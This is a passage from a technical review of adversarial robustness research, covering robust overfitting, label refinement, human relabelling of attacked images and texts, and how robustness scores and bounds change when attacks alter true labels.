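Tian and Mao attribute the difficulty to what they call local dispersion, which is how far apart two random points in the ε-ball around an image end up after both are attacked. This distance grew during training, even though the attacked images moved closer to the originals on average. Test images then resemble the attacked training images less, which makes generalisation harder. Tian and Mao prove an upper bound on the gap between training and test error that grows with dispersion, but an upper bound and a correlation don't show that dispersion causes the overfitting.

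Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, attribute robust overfitting to the cut in the learning rate. In their experiments, it began whenever they cut the rate and did not occur when they didn't. They argue that smaller updates let the model memorise the perturbations in its training data. For example, an attack adds dog features to a picture of a cat, and the model learns to associate those features with the label "cat". Pictures of dogs then become easier to attack, because features of their own class now push the model towards "cat". As expected under this account, the rates at which models mistook cats for dogs and dogs for cats became more similar after the cut, as did the rates for other pairs of classes.

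This mechanism is close to the label-noise account, since in both the model memorises labels that conflict with the perturbed input. Here, though, the conflict involves features that the model uses, so it requires no change in what people see. Wang and colleagues object that theories based on memorising labels can't explain why ordinary training hardly overfits. Dong and colleagues reasonably answer that ordinary training has no perturbations to create the noise, and that adding them once was enough to produce double descent. Their models also showed double descent at a fixed learning rate, so cutting the rate isn't always necessary, though they trained for 1,000 epochs without weight decay.

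The two accounts also differ on large radii. Wang and colleagues found that robust overfitting increased up to a radius of about 10/255 and then decreased, whereas the noise bound only grows with ε. This is weak evidence against label noise, because the bound holds only for small perturbations, and a model that can't fit strongly attacked images can't memorise their labels either. The evidence at small radii is consistent, as *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) also reports milder overfitting at 2/255 than at larger radii.

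Other work explains robust overfitting by which examples the model fits. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) compares the losses of training images in runs with and without overfitting. According to Tian and Mao, its conclusion that fitting low-loss examples causes the overfitting appears to conflict with another account that attributes it to high-loss examples. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) finds the same overfitting in distributionally robust training and attributes it mainly to ignoring statistical error, the difference between a finite sample and the true distribution. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists further proposed explanations, including the stability of the training algorithm and the complexity of the representations a model must learn. Several of these explanations may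 be partly right, and none requires the attack to change the true label distribution.

### Label refinement since 2024

In *Soften to Defend*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) build on the label-noise account by mixing each inherited label with a running average of the model's own predictions on the clean and attacked versions of the image. This method needs no separately trained teacher. They also report that the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters keeps growing once robust overfitting begins, as it does when an ordinary model memorises wrong labels.

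Their comparison on CIFAR-10, again under AutoAttack, includes methods that know less about each image or don't touch the labels.

| Training method | Change to the labels | Best epoch | Final epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | none | 47.7% | 40.2% |
| With label smoothing | same softening for every image | 48.4% | 44.6% |
| With temporal ensembling | mixed with the model's past predictions | 50.6% | 49.6% |
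| With the method of Yu and colleagues | mixed with averaged clean and attacked predictions | 51.2% | 50.2% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | none | 50.6% | 49.9% |

Label smoothing spreads a fixed share of the probability evenly over all classes, so it contains no information about what an attack did to a particular image. It still halves the drop between the best and final epochs. Adversarial weight perturbation trains the model to keep its loss low when its parameters change slightly. It keeps the inherited labels and finishes within 0.3 percentage points of training with refined labels. Better labels may well help, but these results don't show that they help by correcting wrong labels, because making memorisation harder has nearly the same effect.

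Yu and colleagues also trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomised. With ordinary labels, the model eventually fitted almost the whole training set, including the wrong labels. With refined labels, its training accuracy stayed below the share of labels that were correct. This shows that refining the labels limits how much the model fits label noise, but not that adversarial training creates such noise.

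More recent work uses soft labels for other purposes. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) adjusts how soft the labels are for each class to reduce differences in robustness between classes. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) finds that, on images attacked to fool the student, the teacher's top prediction matched the original label more than 94% of the time even when the teacher was uncertain. Explicitly correcting the teacher's mistakes brought little further benefit. So soft labels can be useful even when there are few wrong answers to correct.

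Comparing refined labels with the labels people give the same attacked images would test the label-noise account directly. Neither Dong and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues made that comparison.

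## People relabelling attacked images and text

People can act as the label oracle by labelling an attacked input without seeing the original. If they agree on a label that differs from the original's, the perturbation has moved the input across the true class boundary. If they agreed about the original but disagree about the attacked version, the label probabilities have changed, even if the most common label is the same.

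Relabelling misses some changes in P(Y|X), such as the one caused by the dark corner pixel on the ambiguous digits. People also disagree with dataset labels on clean inputs, so their error rate on attacked inputs means little unless it is compared with their error rate on clean ones.

### Digits altered to look like other digits

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for the opposite of an ordinary adversarial example: a perturbation within ε that changes the label people give but not the model's answer. They call the result an invariance-based adversarial example. (Over-robust examples in graphs are the same kind of error, with a Bayes classifier in place of people.)

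Their automated attack on MNIST doesn't consult a model at all. To alter an 8, for example, it works as follows:

1. Take training images of other digits and make variants of each by rotating, shifting, shearing and resizing it, within limits that leave the digit recognisable.
2. Find the variant closest to the 8.
3. Move each pixel of the 8 towards that variant by at most ε.

Another version limits the number of changed pixels instead of the size of each change. It groups the pixels that differ into clusters, tries every combination of clusters, and uses a generative model to help choose a plausible result. Its successful examples changed about 25 of an image's 784 pixels. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand using an image editor that enforced the limit on ε.

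Tramèr and colleagues had 40 people each label 100 digits, half of them unaltered. They counted a perturbation as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the perturbed digit agreed on a new label. Everyone agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two, so ordinary human error explains almost none of the changes in label.

| Perturbation | Digits whose human label changed |
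|---|---|
| Automated, few pixels changed | 55% |
| Automated, ε = 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, ε = 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated, ε = 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, ε = 0.4 | 88% |

At ε = 0.4, the person with the image editor succeeded more than twice as often as the algorithm, so the algorithm's success rate is far below the share of digits that can change label within that radius. All of these rates are lower bounds, because a better search might succeed more often and digits people were undecided about count as failures.

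These results are consistent with the finding of Bhagoji and colleagues that MNIST images of different classes are almost always too far apart for an attacker to turn them into the same image at these radii. The altered digits lie between those images, where people can still read a label.

Robust models did worse than an undefended network on the digits whose human label had changed. At ε = 0.3, the undefended network gave the new label for 33% of these digits, while a network adversarially trained at that radius gave it for none. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at a range of radii and found that agreement with people fell as the training radius grew. Even a network trained at 0.2 did worse than the undefended one on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

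They also tested a certified model, which is mathematically proven to give the original label for 87% of test digits under any perturbation up to ε = 0.4. On the automated examples at ε = 0.4, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

The 63% and 12% depend almost entirely on the attack. A model that never changes its answer is right exactly when the label hasn't changed, and the label stayed the same for 63% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is still valid, but it guarantees that the model keeps the original label, which is often wrong at this radius.

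Tramèr and colleagues use a constructed distribution to explain how a model can ignore such large changes and still do well on ordinary test data. The sign of one feature, which is either −0.5 or +0.5, determines the true label. A second feature is either −1 or +1, and its sign matches the label 95% of the time in the curated dataset. An attacker with ε = 0.99 can reverse the sign of the first feature but not of the second. A classifier that uses only the second feature therefore has about 95% robust accuracy when perturbed inputs keep their original labels, but the attacker can always make it disagree with the true rule.

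MNIST has features like the second one, such as the number of bright pixels. This number helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, and perturbations of 0.4 don't destroy it, but it would presumably be a poor guide to handwriting in general. Rotating and shifting the training images made robust models agree with people more often, but models trained at large radii still did worse than the undefended network.

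### Why a distance can't define the permitted changes

A smaller radius prevents some of these label changes, but it excludes perturbations that a good classifier should ignore. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance "aligned" with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any with a different label.

The post office's heavy rate starts at 0.50 kg, so a parcel of 0.45 kg is closer in weight to one of 0.55 kg, which has a different label, than to one of 0.10 kg, which has the same label. Weight is therefore not aligned with the post office's rule. Suppose a classifier must give the same answer for every parcel within some radius of 0.45 kg. If the radius is below 0.05 kg, the classifier may still be wrong about the 0.10 kg parcel, but a radius large enough to include that parcel forces it to be wrong about the 0.55 kg one.

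The same happens with images. Tramèr and colleagues show two perturbations of equal ℓ2 norm applied to a photograph of a goldfinch. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other is random noise that nobody would notice.

Their lemma states that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. The proof goes in both directions:

- Given an aligned distance, keep one labelled example of each class and give every new input the label of the nearest example. The example with the right label is always the nearest, so this classifier makes no mistakes.
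- Given a perfect classifier, define the distance between two inputs as 0 if it gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. This distance is aligned.

Anyone who could define a distance that permits exactly the label-preserving perturbations would therefore have already solved the task. The lemma still allows a safe radius for a particular dataset, but that radius may exclude many harmless changes.

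### Photographs that defeated the most robust CIFAR-10 model

The usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 looks like a safe choice of this kind. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tested this radius with the most robust model they could train. Under AutoAttack, the model gave the original label for 73.71% of the 10,000 test images, a record at the time. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), the model still ranks first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, the standard leaderboard.

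GPT-4 and three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the model got wrong. For each image, they chose one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people worked at their own pace and also labelled the clean versions.

Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. There were 1,902 valid images and 727 invalid ones. In 39% of the invalid images, or about 280, most labellers made the same mistake as the model, because the attack had produced a visible animal or object of another class. The other invalid images showed nothing that people could clearly recognise.

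They then recalculated the scores without the invalid images:

| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Relabelling invalid images gives a different result from dropping them. If the about 280 deceptive images are given the label most people chose, the model classifies them all correctly. Its accuracy on the full 10,000 images is then about 76.5%, with the unrecognisable images still counted as errors.

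The estimate of human accuracy assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the model got right, but nobody checked this. Some of those images may also have changed class. If so, the original label that the model gave them would be wrong, as the certified model's labels were for the altered digits. Bartoldson and colleagues looked for invalid images only among the model's failures, so their recount could only raise the model's score.

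People would also have made some of these errors without the attack. An average of 90.46% implies that they correctly labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues report that this was 25% lower than on the clean versions, so accuracy on the clean versions was about 85% if the drop is relative, or 89% if it is in percentage points. People thus got 11% to 15% of these images wrong without any attack, and the attack accounts for only about 60% to 70% of their errors. The 2,629 images were already difficult, since they include about 630 that the model misclassifies even when clean.

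Three people from one research group are a small sample, and they knew that the images had been attacked. But the rule for validity is generous, since an image counts as valid if one person confidently gives the original label, even if the other two see a different animal. Bartoldson and colleagues published some of the images as an online quiz so that others could add to the evidence.

Curves they fitted to many training runs also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however large the model and dataset become. They argue that the match with the human estimate supports both numbers. The match is suggestive, but the curves extend far beyond any model anyone has trained, and the human estimate depends on the untested assumption about the 7,371 images.

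The study is also relevant to the label-noise explanation of robust overfitting. Dong and colleagues inspected their attacked CIFAR-10 training images and found that the labels still fit. But Bartoldson and colleagues show a training image of a horse that a weaker attack, of the kind used in training, turned into something between a horse and a dog. Inherited labels can therefore be visibly doubtful at 8/255, at least when the attack targets a very robust model. This is only one image, though, and the models in the label-noise experiments were much less robust.

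### How the attacked model affects what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared attacks on robust and ordinary models. They attacked ImageNet photographs of animals using four versions of the same network, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 119 people saw images for a fifth of a second each and sorted each one into one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

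The largest perturbations in the main comparison had an ℓ2 size of 30. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random noise of size 30 doesn't stop people from recognising what a picture shows. A perturbation of this size, spread evenly over the image, would change each colour value by about 20/255. The size is also ten times the perturbation budget used to train the network that produced the strongest effects.

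People's answers hardly changed when the perturbation came from the ordinary network, but about 90% no longer matched the original category when it came from the network adversarially trained at a budget of 3. Both attacks used the same algorithm and limit.

People had to choose one of nine categories, so someone who recognised nothing and guessed would miss the original about 89% of the time. The 90% figure therefore doesn't show that people saw a different animal. In a more informative second experiment, Gaziv and colleagues perturbed each photograph towards a chosen category, and people picked that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the target category under the same limit had no such effect.

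The short viewing time doesn't seem to explain the results, since they were similar from 100 to 800 milliseconds. But people were less sensitive than the models. They needed perturbations about twice as large to be misled as often as a second robust network that the attack had not targeted.

The permitted perturbations are the same for every network, so the label-preservation assumption fails at this radius even for the ordinary network. Attacks on that network don't find the perturbations that change the label, because it has weaknesses that people don't share. Adversarial training removes many of these weaknesses, which leaves the attacker with changes that people can see. This fits the earlier argument that an attack on a perfect model of P(Y|X) would move inputs to where their label is less probable.

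Researchers therefore can't establish that a radius is safe by attacking an ordinary model and checking that people's answers stay the same. The same algorithm may find different images within that radius when it attacks a more robust model.

### Word substitutions

Attacks on text often replace a few words with others meant to be similar. Even one substitution can reverse a sentence's meaning. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts, includes a review in which an attack changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic".

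The broadest human audit is *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023). It used nine word-substitution attacks to fool classifiers that label film and business reviews as positive or negative. The survey had 378 participants. In its main part, each person labelled five attacked texts and five unrelated original ones as positive or negative, and said whether a computer had altered each one.

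| Attack | Given the original label | Suspected of being altered |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| All attacked texts | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| Original texts | 88.8% | 21.4% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people would put 28% of attacked texts in a different class from the original. But people also disagreed with the dataset's label for 11% of the original texts, so the attacks added about 17 percentage points. If people label a review whose sentiment has been reversed as reliably as an ordinary one, the attacks reversed about 22% of the reviews, and BAE and CLARE reversed about 43%. The attacks could also have produced these figures by reversing few reviews but making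 many hard to interpret. Both change the label probabilities, but only a reversal changes the most probable label.

Texts altered by the four attacks at the bottom of the list did not differ significantly from the original texts. Those altered by BAE, CLARE and BERTAttack did, and all three attacks use a language model to suggest words that fit the sentence. A word's opposite often fits as well as its synonym. For example, "the food was awful" is as natural as "the food was excellent". *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) likewise concludes that taking the language model's top 48 or 50 suggestions doesn't work without a further check that the words are similar.

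The share of words changed is the usual measure of perturbation size for these attacks, but it had no detectable effect on whether people gave the original label. Limiting the number of substitutions is therefore a poor way to keep labels fixed. Changing one important adjective can affect the label more than changing several other words.

Papers that introduce an attack have often reported better results from their own checks. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), people's accuracy on film reviews was only 2% lower after the attack. In *TextDecepter* (2020), the labels of original and attacked texts agreed 92% to 93% of the time. Each result comes from 100 attacked texts. The first paper used the majority answer of five people, which hides disagreement that would appear in a survey of individual answers.

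Other small checks have been less favourable. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) found that its own attack kept the original label in 59% of cases and a competing attack kept it in 50%. It attributes the wide range of published rates to the lack of a standard procedure, since results depend on the dataset, the instructions and how strict the evaluators are. Comparisons within one study, such as the table above, are therefore more reliable than comparisons between studies.

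### What the AdvGLUE audit found

AdvGLUE is a benchmark of attacked texts based on GLUE, a popular set of language tasks. According to the abstract of *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), around 90% of the examples that attack algorithms generated either changed the original meaning or misled the human annotators. The paper's detailed figures don't support such a high rate of label changes.

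Most of the rejected examples were never shown to a person. Wang and colleagues first discarded those that failed to fool all three of the models they used, and those that changed more than 15% of the words. Five people then labelled each remaining example, which entered the benchmark only if at least four agreed and their answer matched the original label.

The table gives results for five word-level attacks, calculated from the paper's average rejection rates at each stage. The last three columns are shares of the examples that people saw.

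| Task | Reached human annotators | Fewer than four agreed | Agreed on a new label | Kept the original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 22% | 36% | 18% | 47% |
| Inference (MNLI) | 19% | 45% | 26% | 29% |
| Inference (RTE) | 23% | 32% | 26% | 42% |
| Question answering (QNLI) | 18% | 52% | 18% | 30% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 15% | 37% | 31% | 32% |

People agreed on a new label for 18% to 31% of the examples they saw, which is 3% to 6% of all the examples the attacks generated. The true rate for all generated examples is probably higher than 3% to 6%, because some of the automatically rejected ones must also have changed label. It may still be lower than 18% to 31%, since texts that fool three models could be more likely than others to have changed meaning.

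In a test on unattacked text, the annotators' majority answer also differed from the dataset's label 5% to 15% of the time, depending on the task. Some of the new labels in the table would therefore have appeared without an attack.

The loss of agreement may be stronger evidence of a change in the label probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when annotators always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.74 on ordinary text and from 0.11 to 0.38 on the attacked examples. Dong and colleagues proposed this kind of change for images.

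Misspelling words changed people's labels much less often than replacing them did. On the sentiment task, people agreed on a new label for about 4% of the examples they saw from TextBugger, which misspells words, and about 25% of those from SememePSO, which replaces them. Readers can usually recover a misspelled word but not one that has been replaced.

### Noticing a change is different from changing the label

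People often notice an attack and still give the original label. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people were equally suspicious of texts from Kuleshov and BERTAttack, but gave the original label to 87% of the Kuleshov texts and 71% of the BERTAttack texts. BAE raised less suspicion than almost any other attack, yet tied for the most label changes. Altering more words made people more suspicious but had no measurable effect on the labels they gave.

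An altered text that sounds natural can be worse for a benchmark than a clumsy one. Readers may recognise a clumsy substitution as a mistake and work out what the writer meant. If the new word fits perfectly, they have no reason to doubt it and will label the text they see. Similarly, they will label an altered digit as a 3 if it looks like a normal 3.

An attack can also change the meaning of a text without changing its label. One AdvGLUE example changes a question about which strangers have most "influenced" your life to ask which have most "infected" it, but keeps its original label as a duplicate of another question about influence. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) recommends asking people whether a change preserves the meaning rather than whether two sentences are similar, since people may call sentences similar just because few words differ. Asking about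 meaning is better for judging the quality of an attack, but a "no" still doesn't show that the label has changed. Crowd workers asked a question of this kind in *BERT is Robust!* tended to disagree that the substitutions preserved meaning, but this result can't be converted into a rate of label changes.

The distinction matters because small radii are usually defended on the grounds that nobody can see the perturbation. An invisible perturbation can't change the label people give, but a visible one doesn't have to change it either, since a cat covered in visible noise can still look like a cat. Excluding every perturbation that people notice would therefore rule out many attacks that preserve the label.

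### Label changes by design and by accident

Tramèr and colleagues changed labels deliberately, so their rates measure how often labels can be changed within a given radius. At ε = 0.3, a person could change at least a quarter of MNIST digits into other digits, so the label-preservation assumption is false for those digits. An ordinary attack at that radius may change fewer labels if it finds an easier way to fool the model.

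The CIFAR-10 and text audits measure label changes that nobody intended. We can use these rates to estimate how many labels in an existing benchmark are wrong, and they depend on the model under attack as well as the radius. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack made at least 7% of the test images invalid by Bartoldson and colleagues' rule, although some of those images may have been unclear already. An attacker who tried to change labels at 8/255 could presumably do so more often.

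Unintended label changes are still a predictable result of optimising for the classifier's errors. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* started with a model that paraphrases sentences. Before further training, its paraphrases kept the original label in every case that people checked, but rarely fooled the classifier. After the model was trained to produce successful attacks, its paraphrases kept the label in only 59% of cases. The training also rewarded the model for respecting constraints on the text, but this evidently wasn't enough to prevent label changes.

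In two audits from 2026, edits designed to preserve the label did so at much higher rates. *UNMASK* (2026) tests whether text classifiers rely on irrelevant features by having a language model remove those features with minimal edits. A second check by a language model filters the results. One reviewer examined 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 kept their label, including 49 of 50 online comments and 45 of 50 sentence pairs from an inference task. Most of the failures were subtle, such as a sentence that no longer quite followed from the one before it.

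*EST-PRM* (2026) altered worked solutions to maths problems to test models that grade reasoning step by step. Three annotators checked 500 of the altered solutions. When the attack lengthened a solution by adding steps, the final answer stayed the same 99.2% of the time and the reasoning remained valid 96.4% of the time. Rules built into each attack limited what it could change, and the researchers removed solutions that failed the check before scoring the models.

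The two studies suggest that label changes in attacked text are largely avoidable when the method includes a check for them, though neither can directly replace an audit of word-substitution attacks, because their tasks are different and their edits are more tightly restricted. The standard attack objective has no such check, and limiting the number of changed words or the size of a pixel change is only a rough substitute.

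## What a robustness score measures when labels can change

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies with their original label under attack. If the attack changes the true label of some inputs, the score counts the new, correct label as an error and the old, now incorrect label as a success. The size of this distortion depends on how many labels change and on the attacker's goal.

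### The bound for a fixed set of attacked inputs

Take a fixed set of attacked inputs, and let ρ be the share whose reassigned label differs from the carried-over one. An input whose label hasn't changed counts the same way under both labellings. An input whose label has changed may be an error under one and not under the other. Therefore

|error against carried-over labels − error against reassigned labels| ≤ ρ

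The gap reaches ρ if the model gives every changed input its old label, or gives every one its new label. If it gives some their old label and others their new one, the differences partly cancel. An answer that matches neither label counts as an error under both.

When labels are random, ρ is a poor measure because two labels drawn for the same ambiguous input can differ without any attack. Comparing probabilities is better. At a perturbed input x', the model's answer is correct with probability P'(h(x')|x') under carried-over labels and P(h(x')|x') under reassigned ones. These probabilities differ by at most the total variation distance between P'(Y|x') and P(Y|x'), so the two scores differ by at most the average change in P(Y|X) over the attacked inputs. For the two overlapping normal classes at ε = 0.5, the difference equals this bound. The sign classifier scores 69% under carried-over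 labels and 80% under reassigned ones, and the label probabilities change by 11 percentage points on average.

Small differences between models are the most vulnerable to label changes. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Yu and colleagues, the model trained with refined labels scored 0.3 percentage points higher than the one trained with adversarial weight perturbation, a lead of about 30 of the 10,000 test images. That lead could disappear if changed labels removed 15 correct answers from the first model and added 15 to the second.

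### Ten parcels and two models

The post office charges the heavy rate for parcels weighing 0.50 kg or more. Model A predicts the heavy rate from 0.43 kg and model B from 0.60 kg. Ten parcels weigh 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.41, 0.42, 0.62, 0.75 and 0.80 kg, and both models classify all of them correctly. Someone then adds 0.10 kg to every parcel.

| Weight after the attack | Parcels | Carried-over label | Reassigned label | Model A | Model B |
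|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.40 kg | 4 | light | light | light | light |
| 0.45 kg | 1 | light | light | heavy | light |
| 0.51 and 0.52 kg | 2 | light | heavy | heavy | light |
| 0.72 to 0.90 kg | 3 | heavy | heavy | heavy | heavy |

Model A scores 70% against the carried-over labels and 90% against the reassigned labels. Model B scores 100% and 80%, respectively. Two of the ten labels changed, so ρ is 20%, and A's score rises and B's falls by the same 20 percentage points.

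### The bound for a worst-case attacker

Robust accuracy is supposed to reflect the worst perturbation in the ball, and which perturbation is worst depends on the label we use. Suppose an attacker can change each parcel's weight by up to 0.10 kg and wants B's predictions to differ from the carried-over labels. The attacker can succeed with only one parcel, by reducing its weight from 0.62 kg to 0.52 kg, which B classifies as light. If the attacker leaves the other nine alone, no true label changes, so ρ is zero and B scores 90% under both labellings.

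Another attacker, who wants B's predictions to differ from the reassigned labels, can also raise the 0.41 and 0.42 kg parcels to just over 0.50 kg, where B wrongly classifies them as light. B's score is then 70%. The two worst-case scores differ by 20 percentage points, although the first attack changed no labels.

For worst-case scores, ρ must be replaced by a property of the data. Let M(ε) be the probability that a clean input has a point with a different true label in its ε-ball, or equivalently, that it lies within ε of the true boundary. For all other inputs, the true label is constant throughout the ball, so both attackers are looking for the same errors. The two worst-case errors therefore differ by at most M(ε). No smaller bound holds for every classifier, because the true rule has a worst-case error of zero against reassigned labels and M(ε) against carried-over labels.

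Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, call the corresponding quantity for the Bayes classifier the margin rate. Suppose it is at most τ at the chosen radius. They prove that:

- the Bayes classifier's robust error is within τ of the lowest achievable;
- any classifier with the lowest robust error has an ordinary error within τ of the Bayes error;
- if labels are deterministic, the two classifiers disagree on at most a share τ of inputs.

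The last guarantee fails for random labels. Suppose label 1 has probability 55% in one half of a region and 45% in the other, and 10% of inputs lie within the radius of the dividing line. Under attack, the Bayes classifier is wrong on all of that 10% and on 45% of the rest, so its robust error is 50.5%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a lower robust error, 50%, although it disagrees with the Bayes classifier on half of all inputs.

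A radius that is slightly too large can have the same effect even with deterministic labels. Chowdhury and Urner put half the data at one point with label 0 and half at another with label 1. Once the radius exceeds the distance between the points, the correct rule has a robust error of 100%, while a rule that always predicts the same label has 50%.

### Ceilings from overlapping classes

No classifier can have perfect robust accuracy if the input does not fully determine the label, or if different classes come within 2ε of each other. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, tried to calculate the resulting upper limit on certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a proof shows that the model gives the original label throughout the ε-ball around the input. On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy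 had risen only from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023.

Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the density of each class by kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability at each data point and adds up the bumps.
2. Spread each input and its label evenly over the surrounding ε-ball. This makes the classes overlap more, and Zhang and Sun prove that the Bayes error can't decrease.
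3. Find the most probable label at every point of this spread-out distribution. Count everything within ε of a change in that label as an error.
4. Everywhere else, count the probability of the less likely labels as an error.

For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the ceiling on robust accuracy is 67.49%, and a network trained with a leading certified method reached 60.12%. For Fashion-MNIST at a radius of 0.1, the ceiling is about 75% and the network reached 73.78%. The estimated ordinary Bayes error of these datasets is only 3.1% to 5.2%, so most of the supposedly unavoidable error comes from the robustness requirement.

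Part of that error comes from the choice of labels. Zhang and Sun note that, to count as robust, a classifier must give two nearby inputs the same label even when they lie on opposite sides of a sharp true boundary. A classifier that gives both inputs their true labels therefore fails. If we scored perturbed inputs by their reassigned labels, this part of the error would disappear.

The calculation also counts the perturbation twice. It first moves inputs by up to ε, then requires the moved inputs to be another ε away from the boundary. For the two overlapping normal classes at ε = 0.5, the formula gives an upper bound of 68.4%, but the sign classifier achieves 69.1%. For the two points at −2 and +2, with ε = 1.5, it gives 83%, but the sign classifier achieves 100%. The formula therefore doesn't give a true upper bound, although it can give a close estimate when the densities are smooth.

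The CIFAR-10 figure is doubtful for another reason. The model that Bartoldson and colleagues tested still predicted the original label for 73.71% of test images under AutoAttack at 8/255, four times the radius to which the ceiling applies. Attacks can miss errors, so this result is not certified, but the ceiling could hold only if AutoAttack missed errors on about 6% of the test images.

The density estimate is probably the weakest assumption. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, and the estimated overlap between classes depends on the width of the bumps. The earlier optimal-transport calculation with a Gaussian around each image had the same problem. Zhang and Sun argue that some uncertainty is inevitable because photography and compression lose information, in reply to critics who consider image classes well separated. They cite CIFAR-10H, a relabelled version of CIFAR-10, in which people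 disagreed about the labels of over a third of the images. This is good evidence of label uncertainty, but it doesn't measure how much the classes overlap within 2/255 of an image.

Zhang and Sun also tried a stricter score that requires the model to match the labels of neighbouring inputs as well. Certified accuracy fell from 60.12% to 54.26% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.78% to 41.66% on Fashion-MNIST. On Moons, a synthetic dataset with two overlapping classes, it fell from 84.24% to practically zero. When labels are random, a large enough sample of neighbours will almost always include one with an unlikely label, so even the Bayes classifier would fail. Zhang and Sun suggest that robustness may need a different definition when the drops are this large.

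One option is to count an input as robust if the model's answer changes on no more than a share κ of the ball around it. Zhang and Sun (2024) show in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* that this raises the ceiling on robust accuracy, and that the ceiling rises with κ. They also prove that, for an optimal classifier, each input that passes this test is fully robust within a smaller ball. But an attacker needs only one bad point, so the relaxed score is better suited to random disturbances than to attacks.

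### Scoring against a reference classifier

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* keeps the fixed radius but counts only perturbations that leave a reference classifier's label unchanged. Gosch and colleagues applied the same rule to graphs, with the Bayes classifier as the reference. The rule requires the reference's labels for perturbed inputs, including unnatural ones. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* considers people, a black-box system that the model is meant to imitate, and a teacher model as possible references. People are the natural choice for photographs, but an attack may try thousands of perturbations per image, too many for people to label. A teacher model can label that many, but it may share the tested model's weaknesses. If a perturbation fools both models, the rule excludes it as a label change and the robustness score is too high.

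An easier method is to run an ordinary attack and then discard the inputs whose label changed, but this tends to overestimate robustness. After discarding the parcels at 0.51 and 0.52 kg, model A classifies seven of the remaining eight correctly, or 87.5%. But the attacker could have stopped at 0.45 kg, where both parcels are still light and A classifies them as heavy. An attacker who has to preserve the label would choose that weight, which lowers A's score to 70%.

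Model B scores 90% against the same restricted attacker. The score doesn't count its errors just above 0.50 kg, because the reference label changes there. Detecting them requires a separate penalty for over-robustness, like the one Gosch and colleagues used for graphs.

### Letting the radius vary

A single radius also fits poorly when classes are close together in some places and far apart in others. Chowdhury and Urner illustrate this with two pairs of points, where the points in each pair have different labels. The left pair is at heights 0.9 and 1.1, and the right pair is at 0.9 and 2. A radius above 0.1 would make the left pair conflict, but the right pair would allow a radius of 0.55. A horizontal boundary at height 1 passes the test with a radius of 0.1, even though it is needlessly close to the lower point on the right.

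Their adaptive definition sets the radius at each input to that of the largest ball around it in which the Bayes classifier always assigns the same label. The model makes an error if it misclassifies the input or assigns a different label anywhere in that ball. The Bayes classifier gives points where natural data never fall the label of the nearest class region. By construction, its adaptive error equals its ordinary error, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict.

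This definition requires knowing the distance from each input to the Bayes boundary. Chowdhury and Urner estimate it as a constant c times the distance to the nearest data point with a different label. If c is at most 1/2, balls with these radii around points with different labels can't overlap.

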